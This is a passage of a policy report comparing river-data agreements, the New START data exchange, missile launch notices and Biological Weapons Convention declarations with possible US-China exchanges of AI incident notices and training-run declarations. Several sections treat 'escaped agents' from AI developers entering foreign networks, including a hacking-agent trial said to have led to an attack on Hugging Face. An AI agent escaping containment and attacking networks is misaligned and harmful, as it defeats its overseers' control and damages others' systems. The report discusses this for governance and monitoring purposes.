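| Without an agreement | 10 friendly, 40 hostile | 9 + 12 = 21 |

Data could flow in 78% of the country pairs with an agreement and 42% of the others even if agreements had no effect, because countries that want to share may also be more likely to sign. The surveys cannot rule out this bias. Mukuyu and colleagues wrote that their study focused on measuring exchange rather than explaining it, and raised the possibility that countries that want to share will do so whatever the formal rules. Following one pair of countries through a dispute avoids part of the problem, because the terms stay the same while relations change. On that evidence, fixed terms did not keep data flowing once a government had decided to stop.

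### Where the comparison with AI holds

AI incidents can travel in either direction between two countries, unlike the Brahmaputra, which always flows from China to India. An American agent could enter a Chinese network one month and a Chinese agent could enter an American network the next, so each government has a reason to want the other's notices. This is closer to the position of China and Vietnam, which are each upstream on some of their shared rivers, and it favours a lasting exchange of incident notices. The incentive lasts only while both governments expect incidents to reach them from the other country. If nearly all escaped agents came from American companies, China would depend on Washington for notices much as India depends on Beijing for river data.

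River-data agreements are a poor comparison for training runs. A flood reaches the downstream state whether or not the upstream state has reported it, and the downstream state's own gauge then shows whether the earlier readings were right. After fifty floods, the downstream state knows how far to trust the upstream figures. A training run has no comparable physical effect in the other country, so a government could understate its totals for years without contradicting anything its rival can measure.

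River engineers also agree on what they are measuring. A flow of 4,000 cubic metres per second means the same in Hanoi and Beijing, so the two governments could make it a trigger for sharing data. FLOP could serve the same purpose for training runs, but AI incidents have no such unit.

Secrecy is a smaller obstacle to sharing data on rivers than on AI, although India classifies much of its own flow data for the rivers it shares with its neighbours. Details of a training run may help a competitor build a better model, a risk that flow readings do not carry. The IWMI survey suggests that AI data could follow the pattern of water data, in which governments share data on effects that cross a border more readily than data on what they hold in storage.

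Floods are also seasonal, which gives river offices regular work and a yearly reminder of why they do it. AI incidents can happen at any time, so an AI channel could have a similar routine only if its messages were scheduled.

Some river practices would still transfer. The Vietnamese and Chinese trigger works because the receiver can measure it, and an AI exchange could use the same principle. If China found traces of an American company's agent in a government network and sent them to Washington, Washington would have to reply within a fixed time and send daily updates until the agent was gone, whether or not it agreed that the incident was serious.

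The two governments could also require a sender to report its breakdowns. If a Chinese office could not get information from a developer because of damaged records, it would say so, give a date for the repair and send whatever it had. India received no such partial data in 2017. Because these reports would be specific, others could contradict a government that claimed a breakdown while still supplying a third country.

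Incident notices and training-run declarations should be in separate agreements. India still sent flood warnings after suspending the Indus treaty, since it could present them as humanitarian and separate from water sharing. In a dispute over chips, Washington or Beijing might likewise stop declaring training runs but keep warning about escaped agents, provided that ending one exchange did not legally end the other. Separate agreements might not protect the warnings, however, since the readings that stopped in the Brahmaputra case were themselves flood data.

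## The record of missile and nuclear-arms data exchanges

The United States and Russia had one agreement for exchanging data about their nuclear forces and another for announcing missile launches. Russia stopped sending the force data in February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, but says it still announces its launches. The two agreements therefore provide evidence on whether separate agreements can preserve part of an exchange when relations collapse. The force data are also the closest precedent for training-run declarations, since both reveal a country's strength to a rival.

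### How New START's exchange worked

The New START treaty took effect on 5 February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 nuclear warheads on 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, "deployed" meaning ready for use. Under the treaty, the two governments kept a database of the locations, numbers and technical characteristics of these weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018). They kept it accurate in four ways:

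1. Each government supplied its starting figures within 45 days and updated them every six months. The updates included the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base.
2. Every missile and bomber carried an identifier, a code that tied it to its own entry in the database.
3. Between updates, each side notified the other when a weapon moved or changed status. If Russia put a missile into storage, American analysts could subtract its warheads from the deployed total.
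4. Inspectors tested the figures on site, up to 18 times a year on each side.

At a missile base, the host had to declare the number of warheads on every deployed missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads, as the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains. The host therefore had to declare every figure before it knew which one the inspectors would check.

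A few such visits can deter cheating, just as re-running a small sample of a training run can. The treaty allowed at most ten inspections of this type a year. If the host has given false figures for five of the 50 missiles at every base, ten inspections have about a 65% chance of finding at least one false figure. If the figures are false for only one missile in 50, the chance falls to about 18%, so inspections were better at catching large-scale cheating than small-scale cheating.

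The New START data exchange gave information that satellites could not. The earlier START treaty assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of launcher. Counting launchers therefore gave an upper limit on the number of warheads but not necessarily the real number, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Similarly, an estimate of a data centre's computing power gives an upper limit on the computing done there, but not necessarily the real amount.

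### The totals

In the first figures, the United States had 1,800 warheads on 882 deployed missiles and bombers, and Russia had 1,537 on 521, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*. By March 2012, American warheads had fallen to 1,737 and Russian ones to 1,492, State Department figures show. Each side carried out all 18 of its permitted inspections in 2011.

By early 2021 the United States and Russia had completed 328 inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. That is nearly six notifications a day over ten years. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, gives a similar average of five to six.

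*New START expires*, from buzb.uz, gives a later total of more than 25,000 notifications. That is plausible, because the two sides exchanged nearly 860 in the last six months of the earlier count, and at that rate they would have added about 3,400 by the time Russia stopped.

### How the exchange stopped

The treaty broke down in stages. Inspections stopped on 1 April 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia formally closed its sites to inspectors. According to TASS's *FACTBOX* (2026), Russia complained that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States, because they could not get flights and transit visas or make payments. Moscow argued that inspections under those conditions gave the United States an advantage.

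On 28 February 2023 Russia notified the United States that it was suspending New START, and stopped sending figures and notifications the same day. Washington called the suspension legally invalid and retaliated by withholding its own half-yearly figures starting in March and its notifications starting in June. It also withheld test data from its missiles, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*.

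| Period | Inspections | Half-yearly figures | Notifications of changes | Launch notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 to March 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| April 2020 to February 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| March to May 2023 | No | No | From the United States only | Yes |
| June 2023 to February 2026 | No | No | No | Yes |
| After the treaty expired | No | No | No | Yes, according to Russia |

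Russia and the United States kept exchanging data for almost three years without inspections, including during the first year of the full-scale war. The Russian International Affairs Council traces the suspension to Russia's duty to tell Washington where its heavy bombers were while Ukrainian forces were striking Russian airbases, apparently with help from American intelligence. A notification that had been harmless in 2012 now looked to Moscow like targeting information. American demands to resume inspections added to the pressure.

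Russia also had wider political aims. It said it would return to the treaty only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine, and it wanted British and French forces included in arms talks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The bomber reports may therefore have been the last reason rather than the main one.

The American retaliation did not bring Russia back to the data exchange, and Russia continued to refuse both inspections and meetings of the treaty's commission. Withholding data works as a threat only if the other side still wants those data more than it wants to stop sharing its own.

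### What Washington could still see

In the State Department's 2025 report, US officials had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024. They also judged that Russia was probably close to 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and might have exceeded that limit by a small number at times. They could not determine whether it had without the declarations and inspections that had supplemented American intelligence.

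Satellites and other intelligence could thus rule out a large violation but not a small one. According to the report, inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty either, but they are "uniquely valuable" for judging compliance.

The older data also remained partly useful because nuclear forces change slowly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that adding 400 to 500 warheads to American submarines would take many months, since each vessel would have to return to port. Bombers are an exception, as crews could load them within days or weeks.

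### Expiry and after

In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to respect New START's main limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump said the proposal sounded like a good idea, but he did not take it up, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The offer did not include verification, so it would have preserved the limits without restoring the data exchanges.

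Trump wanted a new agreement that also covered China, but China refused. On the day the treaty expired, American and Russian officials agreed to restore a high-level dialogue between their armed forces, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026) reported that American officials met Russian officials in Geneva on 23 February and were due to meet Chinese officials the next day. By August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the United States and Russia had gone six months without arms control and had no dialogue on it.

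The November declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin in Shenzhen promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply. Neither the United States nor Russia has announced that it has resumed sending figures on its forces.

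### The 1988 agreement on missile launches

The launch notices are required by an older, much simpler agreement. In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine. A notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile will land. It remains valid for four days, so a short delay does not require a new one. The two countries send the notices through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The agreement has no end date.

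The sender of a launch notice gives away very little. The other side's satellites will detect the rocket's heat within minutes of the launch anyway, so the notice reveals only the timing, not how many missiles the sender has or where its bombers are. The receiver can also check every notice with its own satellites and radars, and a launch without one would be obvious.

The sender also benefits, because it does not want the other side to mistake a test for an attack. This benefit grows when relations are bad. Igor Korotchenko, a Russian military analyst quoted in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026), makes this argument, saying that with advance notice, the crews of early-warning systems can simply track the missile.

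Russia kept the 1988 launch-notification agreement when it suspended New START. In March 2023 a deputy foreign minister said all notifications had stopped, but clarified a day later that launch notices would continue. The United States also committed to continuing them. In November 2024 Russia notified the United States about half an hour before firing its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, although the missile's range was too short for the agreement to apply.

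The best recent evidence that the exchange continues is a statement by Russia's foreign ministry in August 2026. The ministry said that it exchanges launch notices with the United States, according to the state outlet RT, and that it has similar arrangements with several other countries, according to Vesti, another state outlet. It was rejecting an American-led appeal for advance notice of launches, so it had a reason to present its own record favourably. The appeal followed Chinese and North Korean tests rather than Russian ones, which gives the ministry's claim some indirect support.

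### China's launch notices

China and Russia signed an agreement in 2009 that requires them to notify each other of launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, and they extended it for ten years in 2020. They do not publish the notices, so outsiders cannot judge how well the agreement works. Still, the agreement suggests that secrecy is not China's only reason for objecting to a similar one with the United States. China trusts Russia more, and may also be unwilling to accept a routine that Washington wants.

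China has still notified the United States in individual cases. It gave Washington some advance notice before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, although it had suspended talks with the United States on nuclear risks earlier that year because of American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. The Pentagon welcomed the notice as a step in the right direction.

In the next test, on 6 July 2026, a Chinese submarine launched a missile into the South Pacific. An American official complained that China had given the United States only a few hours' notice and too little detail, according to AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026). New Zealand said China had informed Pacific nations two hours before the launch, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US leads international concern after China test-fires missile into Pacific* (2026).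 A Chinese navy spokesperson said only that China had informed the relevant countries in advance.

Both descriptions can be true, because no agreement between China and these countries defines adequate notice. The difference matters to people near the landing area because a ship travelling at 20 knots can cover about 75 km in two hours and almost 900 km in 24.

In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests and space launches, with each notice giving the class of missile, launch window, launch area and planned path (Gokce, 2026, *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches*). China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, rejected the appeal and described his country's notices as "goodwill". A state that regards a notice as a favour can decide each time how early to send it and how much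 to include.

The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary code, already provides for advance notice of missile launches. It has 140 participants, including Russia but not China, according to Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* (2026).

### The early-warning centre that never opened

Russia and the United States once planned to share their launch plans and what their warning systems detected. The need became clear in January 1995, when Russian radar crews thought a scientific rocket launched from Norway might be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the crews. President Boris Yeltsin's portable nuclear command terminal was activated before the officers concluded that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

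In June 2000 Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement to set up a joint centre in Moscow. American and Russian officers would work there together around the clock and compare data on each launch, including the time, place, direction and general type of missile. If one country's radar produced a false alarm, the other's data could expose the mistake within minutes.

The idea had already worked on a small scale. Around New Year 2000, Russian and American officers worked together for several weeks at a temporary centre in Colorado, in case the date change caused computer faults in warning systems. But the permanent centre never opened. The two governments argued over taxes on American equipment and liability for damage, and their dispute over missile defence had grown by the time they might have settled these points.

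The centre probably failed partly because neither side needed it badly enough. Both governments already exchanged launch notices over a link that required no new building, foreign staff or decision on customs duty. The temporary centre, by contrast, had a fixed deadline and little time to negotiate. An AI exchange that began with a joint monitoring centre would risk the same delay. The two governments could instead start by sending short messages between existing offices.

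### Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no system for checking compliance. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange annual declarations instead, and they expanded the list of subjects in 1991. By 15 April each year, a government should report on its high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, vaccine factories and any past weapons work. A government with nothing new to declare can submit a form saying so.

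Members agreed to send a declaration every year, but in most years until about 2020, fewer than half did. The share has since risen to somewhat more than half. A missing declaration can mean that a government has something to hide, that it has no laboratories to report, or that nobody in the responsible ministry filled in the form.

Even a submitted declaration is weak evidence. A small United Nations office collects and circulates the forms but has no authority to check them, and no inspectors visit the laboratories. The Soviet Union took part from the start while running a huge secret germ-weapons programme. In 1992 Russia used the same forms to admit the programme had existed, but its account was incomplete.

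Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a protocol with declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and could expose commercial secrets and American biodefence work.

These declarations have continued for almost four decades, much longer than the New START exchange. They have lasted in large part because they require so little of governments. A government can leave out anything awkward or skip a year without consequence, so it has no reason to withdraw in a crisis.

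### Why launch notices lasted

The launch notices have survived the worst period in American-Russian relations since the Cold War because they remained useful to the sender. The war in Ukraine ended the New START exchange but made the launch notices more valuable, since in a crisis Russia has less reason to reveal where its bombers are and more reason to announce a test.

The two exchanges differed in how far verification depended on the sender's cooperation. A government can check a launch notice with its own satellites, whatever the sender decides. Under New START, the best checks were inspections, which Russia could stop by refusing to admit inspectors. Satellites still gave Washington a rough picture afterwards, but an exact warhead count required Russian consent.

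Keeping the agreements legally separate probably helped too. Russia could suspend New START as a political protest without having to decide what to do about launch notices. Its treatment of the 1988 agreement shows that it still separates some practical warnings from other disputes. The Federation of American Scientists argues that Russia no longer accepts the practice of isolating arms control from other disputes, and that China seems to think similarly, but that may be right only about negotiating new limits.

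China's notice of July 2026 was narrow and easy to provide, yet it arrived late and without much detail, so those two qualities are not enough to make an exchange reliable. China had no agreed deadline and, at the time, no duty to notify Washington at all. The American-Russian notices had to meet a written minimum, had decades of routine behind them, and passed between two armed forces that feared each other's missiles. There are too few cases to tell how much each of these factors contributed to reliability.

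### Where the comparison with AI fails

Inspectors can count warheads, and a missile keeps the same identifier between visits. A training run leaves no object for an inspector to identify and count. Governments could register chips by serial number, but counting chips would not verify a declaration about training runs the way counting warheads verified a declaration about warheads.

AI also changes faster than nuclear forces do. A database updated every six months suited forces that take months or years to change, but a 35-day training run could start after the March update and finish long before the September one. Declarations of runs would therefore need to work more like New START's individual notifications. Old data would also lose value sooner if the exchange stopped. In 2024, American officials could still make good use of Russia's last figures, but two-year-old figures on Chinese training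 runs would reveal little about China's current models.

Governments own their nuclear weapons, and a defence ministry can order its units to report every movement. The states that had signed the treaty could therefore send five or six notifications a day. Even a few declarations of AI training runs a year would depend on what private companies tell their governments.

New START's figures also showed whether each country was within an agreed limit, so an error of ten warheads could matter. Without a limit on training runs, a government receiving a declaration would have less reason to insist on an exact figure. But neither side could accuse the other of a violation simply because a run was large.

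The closest AI equivalent of a missile test may be a planned trial of hacking agents, like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Before the riskiest trials, a government could send its rival the dates, the network addresses the developer will use and a telephone number. If an agent escaped, the rival could check these details against its own logs, much as an air force checks a launch notice against its radar.

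The parallel with missile launches is limited here too. Unlike a missile on its declared path, which comes down in the declared area, an escaped agent can attack from computers that appear in no notice. A hostile government could also announce a trial as cover for a real attack, so the government receiving the notice should still block the agent at once. Nobody outside a company normally sees a contained trial, so a government that never sent these notices would be caught only when something went wrong.
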